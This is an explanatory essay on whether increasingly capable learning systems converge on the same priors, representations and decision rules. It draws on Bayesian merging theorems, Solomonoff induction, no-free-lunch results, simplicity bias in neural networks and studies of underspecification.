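# Do increasingly capable learners converge on the same priors and decision rules?

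## What could increasingly capable learners converge on?

Convergence between learning systems means that separately built systems grow more alike as they get better at their tasks. Long before modern AI, philosophers and statisticians asked whether people who start with different opinions come to agree after seeing the same evidence. Researchers can now also study convergence experimentally by comparing many neural networks from different developers. If capable systems end up with the same assumptions and ways of choosing, a researcher who understands one of them can predict a good deal about the others, including some that nobody has built yet. If they stay different, each developer's choices will continue to affect what its systems assume and how they make decisions.

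### Learners and their assumptions

A learner is any system that makes predictions or choices from data, such as an email filter that adjusts itself whenever its user marks a message as junk. Most learners in the current debate are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how they work. Data pass through layers of connected nodes, and each time the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. No programmer writes the resulting rules by hand.

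Data alone never determine what a learner should predict next. Suppose five points on a graph lie on a straight line. Infinitely many wiggly curves also pass through all five, and they predict different positions for a sixth. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well, such as a preference for the straight line. This definition goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes.

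*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows how to build such a preference. The learner uses a long polynomial, *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² and so on, which can bend through almost any set of points. It minimises the sum of its misfit to the data and a penalty of γ^*j* × *w_j*² on each coefficient, with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers of *x* are penalised more. The learner can still produce a wiggly curve, but when the points form a line it picks the line, because the line fits perfectly with the smallest penalty. Inductive bias can also arise unplanned. In *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), a two-layer network and an eight-layer network learned from the same few points and generalised differently, for reasons that were not obvious from their design.

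A prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees a given set of data, as when a doctor assumes, before any test, that one coughing patient in a thousand has tuberculosis. A neural network has no such list of hypotheses. Still, as Wilson points out, any prior over a model's parameters induces a prior over the functions it can compute, and the penalty on the polynomial has the same effect as a prior that makes large high-order coefficients improbable. A prior is therefore one source of inductive bias, though people often use "prior" loosely to mean all of a network's inductive bias.

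A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses internally to encode an input. For example, a network might encode a photograph of a dog as a vector of several hundred numbers, close to the vector for a photograph of a wolf.

Capability means how well a system performs across many tasks, usually measured by benchmark scores. A model that passes law exams and also writes working software is more capable than one that only translates. Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The two tend to rise together, but capability can also improve without an increase in scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A finding about scale therefore doesn't automatically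 apply to capability.

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of data, such as the next word on billions of web pages. In post-training, it learns from instructions, preferences or rewards. For example, it learns to answer a question, whereas a purely pretrained model might continue with a list of similar questions.

A decision rule is a general procedure for turning beliefs and preferences into a choice. Two examples are "take the option with the lowest average loss, weighting each outcome by its probability" and "plan for the most likely outcome".

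### Where two systems could agree

Agreement between two systems can sit at any of six layers. The table gives each a weather example.

| Layer | What the two systems share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias | A preference among hypotheses that fit equally well | Both extend a run of warm years as a straight line |
| Representation | The internal arrangement of inputs | Both encode foggy mornings close to drizzly ones |
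| Answers and errors | Outputs, including the wrong ones | Both miss the same storm |
| Probabilities | Degrees of confidence | Both give rain tomorrow 40% |
| Preferences | The ranking of outcomes | Both rank a dry, cramped hall above a soaked field |
| Decision rules | The step from beliefs and preferences to a choice | Both minimise average cost |

Most experiments on neural networks concern representations or answers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which compares the networks' inner activations, from functional similarity, which compares their outputs on a task. Treating one as a proxy for the other is risky, as a small example shows.

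Two models can make identical predictions from different internal representations. For example, two weather models might both receive *p*, how far air pressure has dropped below normal, and *h*, how far humidity is above normal. Model A stores *p* and *h* and forecasts rainfall, relative to the average, as 2*p* + 3*h*. Model B stores *p* + *h* and *h* and forecasts 2(*p* + *h*) + *h*, which equals 2*p* + 3*h*, so the two forecasts are always the same. But the models differ in which days they represent as similar. In model A's internal space, an ordinary day (*p* = 0, *h* = 0) is closer to a stormy day (2, 2) than to an odd day with low pressure and dry air (3, −3), at distances of 2.8 and 4.2. In model B's, the ordinary day is closer to the odd day, at a distance of 3.0, than to the stormy day, at 4.5. Models can also share a representation but make different forecasts. A third model could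 store *p* and *h*, as model A does, and forecast *p* − *h*.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved the general point for two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*₁ and then by another, *W*₂. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix, changes the representation in the middle, *W*₁*x*, but not the output, because *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel. This freedom let them choose weights for which the internal vectors, plotted as points, outlined an elephant, while the network still solved its task as well as any network could. Their simulations suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear networks.

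Braun and colleagues found that, among all the networks that solve a task, those with the smallest total weights share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data fix completely. A network that must keep working when noise disturbs its weights also needs a representation specific to the task, but a network can perform well on new inputs without one. Two networks may therefore have similar representations because their training method favours small or robust weights, rather than because the task can be solved in only one way.

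*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems to point the other way. It shows that representational similarity, under one strict definition, guarantees functional similarity on every deterministic task derived from the input. That definition requires functional similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the input, and a representation that preserves the whole input also preserves whatever can be computed from it. The result concerns what information a representation makes available. The third weather model has the information needed to issue model A's forecast but issues a different one.

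Further down the table, learners can agree on probabilities and costs but give different advice because they use different decision rules. Suppose a concert organiser asks two advisers whether to move indoors, and both put the chance of rain at 40%. Moving costs 3,000 euros, while rain on an outdoor concert would cost 10,000. One adviser minimises average cost. Staying outside costs 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 euros on average, so this adviser recommends moving. The other plans for the most likely outcome, a dry evening, and recommends staying outside.

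The same disagreement could instead come from different preferences. Suppose the second adviser also minimises average cost, but considers a wet concert only half as bad, at 5,000. The average cost of staying falls to 2,000, so the second adviser again recommends staying. An observer who saw only the two recommendations could not tell whether the advisers differed in their preferences or in their rule. Philosophers have devised cases to separate decision rules. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which someone must choose after a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of that choice.

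### The truth, each other, or a standard

Increasingly capable learners could converge on the truth, on one another, or on a standard of rationality such as the laws of probability.

Suppose that on mornings with certain conditions, it later rains 30% of the time. A forecaster who says 30% rain and 70% dry on those mornings matches the actual frequencies. Two others who both say 60% rain and 40% dry agree with each other, and their numbers are consistent, but they are wrong about the weather. A fourth says 30% rain and 80% dry. This forecaster is right about the rain but violates the laws of probability, because the two numbers add up to 110%. The forecaster is therefore open to a Dutch book, a set of individually acceptable bets that together lose money whatever happens.

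Truth is the only one of these targets that guarantees another, because learners that all reach the truth about the same question must agree about it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) applies this to language models, which would all become the same distribution if they could perfectly fit the one that generates their text. Real models don't fit it perfectly. Models that differed only in their random starting point came to agree on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on other words their agreement could be lower at the end of training than before it began. Even a model that fit the text perfectly would only be accurate about what people write, which is sometimes false.

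Learners can converge on the same errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers about the world's writing systems from four language models. The models attributed too much to some scripts and too little to others in nearly the same pattern, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Anyone who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the models' shared errors. The study attributes the pattern to the body of text on which the whole field trains its models.

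The best-known conjecture in the area therefore has two parts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the possibility that all strong networks represent the world in the same way from its bolder proposal that this shared representation is also a statistical model of reality. Evidence that networks share a representation does not by itself support the bolder proposal.

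### Four reasons why systems might agree

Two systems may agree because both learned about the same world. For example, cats and dogs differ in ways that any good learner would pick up, whether from photographs or from text. This is the only cause of agreement that one should expect to carry over to a system with a new design and new data.

Shared training data is a simpler explanation. The language models Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo come from different organisations, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that all four draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. Models trained on the same text can learn the same mistakes as well as the same facts.

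Shared training methods are a third possibility. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, which weighs the parts of an input by their relevance to each other. Huh and colleagues add that researchers' common habits, their wish to imitate human reasoning and the hardware available to them can also make designs more alike. Researchers can look for the effect of design by comparing untrained networks, which have not yet been influenced by the world, training data or other models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) did this with a standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and found 0.864 for untrained language models against 0.612 for trained ones, so by this measure training made the models less alike. *Displacement Geometry* also tested untrained networks, using a measure based on the displacements between inputs' vectors, and found a similarity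 close to zero. How much similarity can be attributed to design therefore depends heavily on the measure used.

The remaining cause is copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a widely used and legitimate method, which companies apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. It also accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, but Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports a joint advisory in which three US security agencies also accused them, along with three other developers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown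 Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a growing use of American models' output, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A model that learned from Claude's answers will resemble Claude, but the resemblance is not evidence that both found the same truth independently.

### Why a trend with capability does not settle the cause

Many studies rank existing models by capability and test whether the stronger ones are more alike. A positive correlation is a real finding, but it does not by itself show which of the four causes are responsible. Stronger models have usually learned from more data about the world and from more of the same web pages. Their developers may also have borrowed more of each other's methods and trained more on other models' outputs.

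Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired each model only with models from other developers, so that companies distilling their own models would not inflate the result. This is a sensible precaution, but it cannot rule out copying between companies, which is what the Chinese developers are accused of.

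Comparing different designs after the fact has a similar problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models of one design had higher CKA scores with each other than with a fourth model of a different design. This suggests an effect of architecture, but a nearest-neighbour score did not separate the two groups, and according to the study, a model's design tends to go together with the data and tasks its developers choose for it.

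Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares networks of three designs, only one of them a transformer, trained on the same collection of web text with six random starting points for each design. All of them went through similar phases, so at least this similarity does not require a common architecture. Their predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer word sequences.

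In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) intervened on post-training to study why a language model gives nearly the same answer each time someone requests a metaphor. They took a pretrained Llama model and added one example comparing time to a sandwich to about a thousand post-training examples. The sandwich comparison did not become common, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers when asked for a metaphor about time. A single added example was enough to make a comparison much more common if the model already favoured it, but the sandwich comparison needed five to seven copies. The experiment examined uniformity within one model, not between models, but it suggests that post-training can bring out a uniformity already present from pretraining.

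The shared world and the shared data are the hardest pair to separate, because web text records the world and is also training data for nearly every model. Comparing a vision model with a language model helps, since the two have few training files in common. A clean test would need learners trained on non-overlapping records of the same world, but *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that completely independent training data is not achievable for models of today's size.

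## Must learners that start with different priors end up agreeing?

Mathematicians can study an idealised version of this question without training any models. They prove what must happen to the predictions of learners that see the same data but start from different priors. Under some conditions these learners must come to agree, and the main dispute is over how restrictive those conditions are.

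### Two learners and a coin

Suppose two learners watch the same coin and predict each toss. Neither knows the coin's bias, meaning its long-run share of heads, so each starts with a prior over the possible biases. Beta distributions are convenient priors for this problem. A learner with the prior Beta(*a*, *b*) gives heads a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) on the first toss. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, Bayes' rule changes this to (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). So *a* and *b* work like counts of heads and tails from before the experiment.

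The first learner starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally probable. The second starts from Beta(20, 2) and strongly expects heads.

| Tosses seen | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(20, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 61/102 = 0.598 | 80/122 = 0.656 |
| 6,000 heads in 10,000 | 6,001/10,002 = 0.600 | 6,020/10,022 = 0.601 |

The second learner's 22 imaginary tosses still matter after 100 real ones but hardly matter after 10,000. Statisticians say the data have washed out the priors.

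### The merging theorem

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, which covers any kind of observation, not only coin tosses. Suppose two learners see the same data and update by Bayes' rule, and let *P* and *Q* be their prior probability distributions over all infinite sequences of observations. The theorem requires *Q* to be absolutely continuous with respect to *P*, which means that every event with positive probability under *Q* also has positive probability under *P*. The second learner must then assign probability 1 to their forecasts merging. If the condition holds in both directions, both learners must do so.

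Two learners merge when the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, shrinks to zero. This is a strong form of agreement because the events include ones about the whole infinite future. Learners can agree about the next observation long before they agree about the distant future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with simulations, follows two learners with the priors Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) as they watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the total variation distance is still 0.23 because they disagree by 23 points about whether the long-run share of heads will exceed roughly 64%.

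The theorem's guarantee is also relative to a learner's own prior. Both learners in the simulation spread their belief smoothly over all biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. As QuantEcon points out, the theorem therefore does not cover this coin. The two learners still merge with each other, but proving this requires a different theorem.

### How agreement can fail

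Merging fails completely if one learner is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75. Neither can learn anything from the tosses, so their forecasts stay 45 percentage points apart forever.

Less dogmatic learners can also fail to merge. Suppose one learner starts from Beta(1, 1) and treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant. Another gives 70% probability to the same view and 30% to the tosses strictly alternating between heads and tails. If the tosses do alternate, the second learner soon predicts each one almost perfectly, while the first keeps giving heads about 50%. The first learner gave every finite run of tosses a positive probability, but it gave the infinite alternating sequence probability zero, which is enough to prevent merging.

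Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, proved a general result that covers this case. One learner's prior *P* splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's prior *Q*, with weight δ, and a part concentrated on events to which *Q* gives probability zero, with weight 1 − δ. If the two learners share evidence that eventually settles every question, *P* must give probability δ to merging and 1 − δ to polarising, in which the total variation distance between their beliefs rises to its maximum of 1. In the coin example δ is 0.7, so the second learner should give 70% probability to merging with the first and 30% to polarising.

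Even learners that have ruled out nothing can disagree more after seeing the same finite evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two each from parties A and B. The first expert gives party A a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn which two candidates won the primaries and update correctly by Bayes' rule. The first expert thinks party A picked its weaker candidate and party B its stronger one, and so lowers party A's chance to 1/3. The second expert had considered party A's nominee the strongest of the four candidates, and so raises its chance to 2/3.

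Requiring rational learners to satisfy absolute continuity would mean choosing a prior with respect to which theirs must be absolutely continuous, and Nielsen and Stewart find no principled way to choose one. In a space as large as that of all infinite sequences, every prior rules out something that another prior allows. They also consider John Earman's suggestion that shared judgements about what is impossible help to define a scientific community. Merging within such a community would be unsurprising, but only because its members agreed on so much at the start. Dutch book arguments don't justify the requirement either, since a prior can obey all the laws of probability and still rule out what another allows.

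Learners can also agree in their predictions of every future observation but disagree about what explains it. For example, two readers may see that 70% of a restaurant's reviews are good. One assumes that the reviews are honest and concludes that the food is good. The other suspects that the owner wrote many of them and concludes that it is mediocre. More reviews will make the 70% estimate more precise, but they won't show which explanation is right. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* analyses this problem for Bayesian learners who are unsure how to interpret their signals. Different combinations of facts and interpretations can produce the same long-run frequencies, so differences in the priors may persist even with unlimited data.

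### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of hypotheses that the available data cannot separate. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2040.

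Under Bayes' rule, a learner's odds between two hypotheses after seeing some data are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The green and grue hypotheses give every emerald examined so far the same probability, so the ratio is 1. If one learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for green and another starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 for grue, both still have those odds after a million emeralds.

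Goodman argued that whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on the language one starts from. He was answering the objection that "grue" is artificial because it has a date built into it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2040 and otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2040 and otherwise bleen.

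This does not contradict the merging theorem, because the first emerald examined in 2040 will separate the two hypotheses. A learner could then move its belief to a version of grue with a later date, but its probabilities for all the possible dates add up to at most 1, so the total probability of the remaining dates shrinks toward zero as the years pass. If the learner gave green any probability, green must eventually become more probable than all the remaining versions of grue combined. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and at any given time some versions of grue fit the evidence as well as green does.

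### Could simplicity supply a common prior?

Disagreement would matter less if every learner had a reason to start from the same prior. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate for this shared prior that formalises Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. It considers every process for generating the sequence that a computer program could describe, and gives each a positive weight that halves with every extra bit in the program. Its prediction is the weighted average of the processes' predictions.

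Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to such a mixture because it gives positive probability to every event that any of its component processes does. So if a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to that process's true probabilities with probability 1. The mixture's total loss is also bounded relative to that of each process. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster loses −log₂ *p* bits when an event it gave probability *p* happens. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of process *i* by more than −log₂ *w*(*i*) bits, where *w*(*i*) is the process's initial weight. For a process with an initial weight of one in a thousand, this is about 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

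These guarantees hold for any positive weights, not only those that favour short programs. Two learners with very different measures of simplicity would both converge on the truth in a computable world. But no computer can run such a learner, as Sterkenburg proves by adapting an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any learner that a computer can run, the proof builds a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next digit to which the learner gave a probability of at most 50%. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the learner never converges on it. Every real learner therefore has patterns that it can never learn, and these may differ from one learner to another.

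Another version of the approach, which the mathematician Leonid Levin made precise in the early 1970s, gives up full computability and asks only that a program can approximate the prior's values from below. The choice of programming language still matters. Let *K_U*(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* in the language *U*, meaning the length of the shortest program in *U* that prints *x*. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

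*K_U*(*x*) ≤ *K_V*(*x*) + *c*.

The proof uses an interpreter for *V* written in *U*, with length *c*. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in *V* turns it into a program in *U*. Since *c* does not depend on *x*, it becomes negligible for long and complex data. People therefore often cite the theorem as evidence that simplicity is objective.

For finite data, though, *c* can be arbitrarily large. Suppose it is 1,000 bits, the length of a tiny 125-byte program. The weights that two learners give the same hypothesis could then differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. To overcome this, a learner would need 1,000 observations, each twice as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival. A language with a one-symbol command for "grue" would make grue simpler than green, and no emerald examined before 2040 would count against it. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm =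 Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this dependence on the language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, because someone could choose the language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

A defender can reply that nobody uses languages with a command for grue, and that interpreters between ordinary programming languages are small compared with modern training sets. This is a reasonable defence of agreement in practice, but it assumes that learners already share a sense of which languages are ordinary, which the theorem doesn't supply.

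### What success requires learners to share

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can do without assumptions. In one version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, every learner that sorts inputs into two classes gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of nine out of ten objects, each labelled 0 or 1, and must guess the tenth. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one with a 0 in tenth place and one with a 1, so either guess is right for half of them.

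In a second version, from the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly although another learner does perfectly. This result needs no averaging. A learner that succeeds must therefore have an inductive bias that suits its tasks, and two learners that succeed in the same world must have compatible biases to that extent. If two weather models forecast European winters well, they must extend past patterns to new winters in much the same way.

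But this applies only to what the learners were tested on. Suppose two learners answer ten yes-or-no questions, and only the first six are scored. Each can get all six right and still answer the other four in any of 16 ways. Similarly, the two weather models might give completely different forecasts for the tropics if nobody checked them there.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that people draw too pessimistic a lesson from Wolpert's version. It averages over all possible labellings, and almost all of these are close to pure noise. The chance that a random string can be compressed by at least 20 bits is less than one in 500,000, whereas real datasets from many fields compress a great deal. If real problems share this kind of structure, one bias towards simplicity can help with all of them,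 and there is less need for specialised learners in each field. The argument gives capable learners a good reason to share a broad preference for simple patterns, but it does not determine which of two simple patterns they will prefer when their data don't settle the choice.

### What capable agents must know

A newer theorem makes no assumption about an agent's prior and starts from what the agent can do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This "world model" is an approximation of the transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video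 generators and simulators.

The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a chain of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such chains, as when a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For any transition with true probability *p*, an observer can then work out an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

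√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes opens a door. An observer asks it to choose between aiming for at most *k* openings in *n* pulls and aiming for more than *k*. A competent robot picks the more probable goal. By varying *k*, the observer finds the point at which the robot switches goals, which reveals how often the lever opens the door.

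Suppose the door opens 30% of the time and the robot's failure rate is 10%. If the robot can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth, and with 10,001 steps it is within 0.7 points. Two such robots must nearly agree, since both are close to the true value. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the error at 101 steps could be about 1.5 points, more than the probability itself, so the robot might not have learned that the door can open at all.

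The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also see the whole state and always act the same way in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these last two assumptions and to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

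This result gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect capable agents to agree, but it shows only that they have the same information about how their environment works. They may encode that information differently, and since their goals come from outside, the theorem does not constrain what they would prefer if left to themselves.

### Which conditions real training meets

Modern language models roughly meet the merging theorem's requirement of shared data, because they learn from overlapping collections of text. But their training uses a finite amount of data and adjusts weights in small steps rather than applying Bayes' rule. They also meet the absolute continuity requirement only in part. A language model normally gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so it rules out no finite text. That does not guarantee absolute continuity, since the learner that never noticed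 the alternating coin also ruled out no finite run of tosses.

A model may also be unable to represent the true process. QuantEcon describes a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false, so it settles on the one closest to the truth and its forecasts stay wrong. Two models with different designs could settle on different approximations, even with unlimited data.

No real system can carry out Solomonoff induction, but some training methods may imitate it. Musat proved a link between small weights and short programs for a class of networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. Penalising large weights in such a network resembles preferring short programs if training finds the best possible solution. Real training does not guarantee this, so experiments are needed to determine whether actual networks favour simple functions, and whether they favour the same ones.

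The lesson of the no-free-lunch theorems applies most directly to real training, because it requires only that different models succeed at the same tasks, and developers test their models on many of the same benchmarks. The world-model theorem fits a simulated environment with fixed rules better than it fits the real world, where websites change, markets react to the agents that trade in them, and some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. An agent that is reliable only on short tasks needs only a coarse model of its surroundings, so two such agents can have quite different models.

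## Do neural networks and language models share a prior?

A prior is relative to some data. Before any training, a network's random weights already make some functions more probable than others. After pretraining, a language model also has expectations about a coin or a man's lifespan before a prompt gives it any evidence. Two language models could have the same expectations about coins just because they learned from the same web pages, even if their untrained networks favoured different functions.

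### The bias of an untrained network

Researchers estimate an untrained network's prior over functions by setting its weights at random, recording which function it computes, and repeating. The prior probability of a function *f* is the share of random settings that produce *f*. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this with 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network that turns seven binary digits into one. Seven digits allow 128 inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

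The network strongly favoured simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. If all functions were equally probable, the same one would almost never come up twice in 100 million draws. A function's probability was at most about 2^(−*aK* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are constants and *K* measures how long the function's list remains after a standard compression method shortens it. A list of 128 zeros compresses well, so it counts as simple. *K* is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list.

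Simplicity bias matters because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. When a network learns from 64 of the 128 inputs, 2⁶⁴ functions fit those examples, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. To test whether simplicity bias makes the difference, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in networks with the tanh activation function by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which makes complex functions more probable. These networks still fit the training examples, but when the target function was simple, they made many more mistakes on new inputs than networks with the stronger bias. When the target was very complex, both did badly.

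Networks with ReLU, another common activation function, had nearly the same prior as the strongly biased tanh networks. But even the same network, trained from 1,000 different random starting points, learned many different functions that all fitted the same training examples.

Goldblum and colleagues found simplicity bias in language models too. They generated sequences of ten binary symbols with untrained copies of GPT-2 and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest pattern that produces it when repeated, so 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences came up exponentially more often than complex ones, and pretraining strengthened this bias. They also tested GPT-3, which is pretrained, on number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula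 became more complex, and the largest version assigned simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

The GPT-3 result could partly reflect number sequences in its training text. Training text can't explain the bias of the untrained GPT-2 networks, but that bias was towards repetition, a much cruder kind of simplicity.

### Small weights and short programs

These experiments used rough measures of complexity. A theorem that Musat proved in 2026 uses Kolmogorov complexity itself. It concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers again and again and have a memory that can grow without limit. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let *K*(*f*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, and let *N*(*f*) be the smallest possible sum of absolute weights, in units of δ, for a network that computes *f*. Then, as *K*(*f*) grows, the ratio between the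 two sides of this formula approaches 1:

*N*(*f*) ≈ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*).

For example, if the shortest program for a function is 2²⁰ (about a million) bits long, the formula gives a minimum of about 2²⁰/20, or 52,000, units of weight.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Listing a network's non-zero weights and their positions gives a program. With *n* such weights, each position takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the program has about *n* log₂ *n* bits. A network with a small sum of weights has few non-zero weights, so its program is short. To convert a program into a network, the proof encodes the program's bits in the choice of which weights are non-zero and adds a small circuit that reads and runs the program.

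Musat states the result for a looped transformer but expects it to hold for most looped designs that can run any program. If so, a penalty on large weights would push very different architectures towards roughly the same measure of simplicity. But even if the formula were accurate to within 1%, two architectures' measures could differ by thousands of bits for a function whose shortest program is a million bits long. Which of two similar functions is simpler could then depend on the architecture, just as whether "green" is simpler than "grue" could depend on the language.

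The theorem also doesn't imply that random weights favour short programs, because it describes only the best possible network. Musat considered increasingly large looped networks with weights drawn independently at random. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost none of these networks ever produce output. If that number grows without limit, networks with small weights almost never occur. Mingard and colleagues' finding about ordinary networks therefore doesn't automatically carry over to looped ones.

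### Equal scores, different behaviour

Trained networks can behave differently even when they share a preference for simple functions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of a small output layer. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

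The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where neither sentence implies the other. Guessing would give 50%, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words works well enough on the training data, and some copies relied on this crude rule much more than others.

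D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their examples, ten models were trained to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, differing only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. Two of the models had almost the same calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type.

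These results are compatible with simplicity bias. When several functions fit the data and are about equally simple, small random differences in training can determine which one a network learns.

### Does scale shrink the differences?

D'Amour and colleagues also compared 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 30 copies of BiT, a larger and more accurate one. The table shows how often two copies of the same model disagreed about an image.

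| Model | Ordinary photographs | Same kinds of object in unusual settings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 9.4% | 25.3% |

Copies of the larger model, BiT, disagreed less, but their disagreement still more than doubled in unusual settings. Size may not be the reason they disagreed less, because all the BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights and the ResNet-50 copies did not. More accurate models also make fewer mistakes to disagree about. On images with heavily reduced contrast, accuracy varied more among the BiT copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points compared with 0.8 for the ResNet-50 copies.

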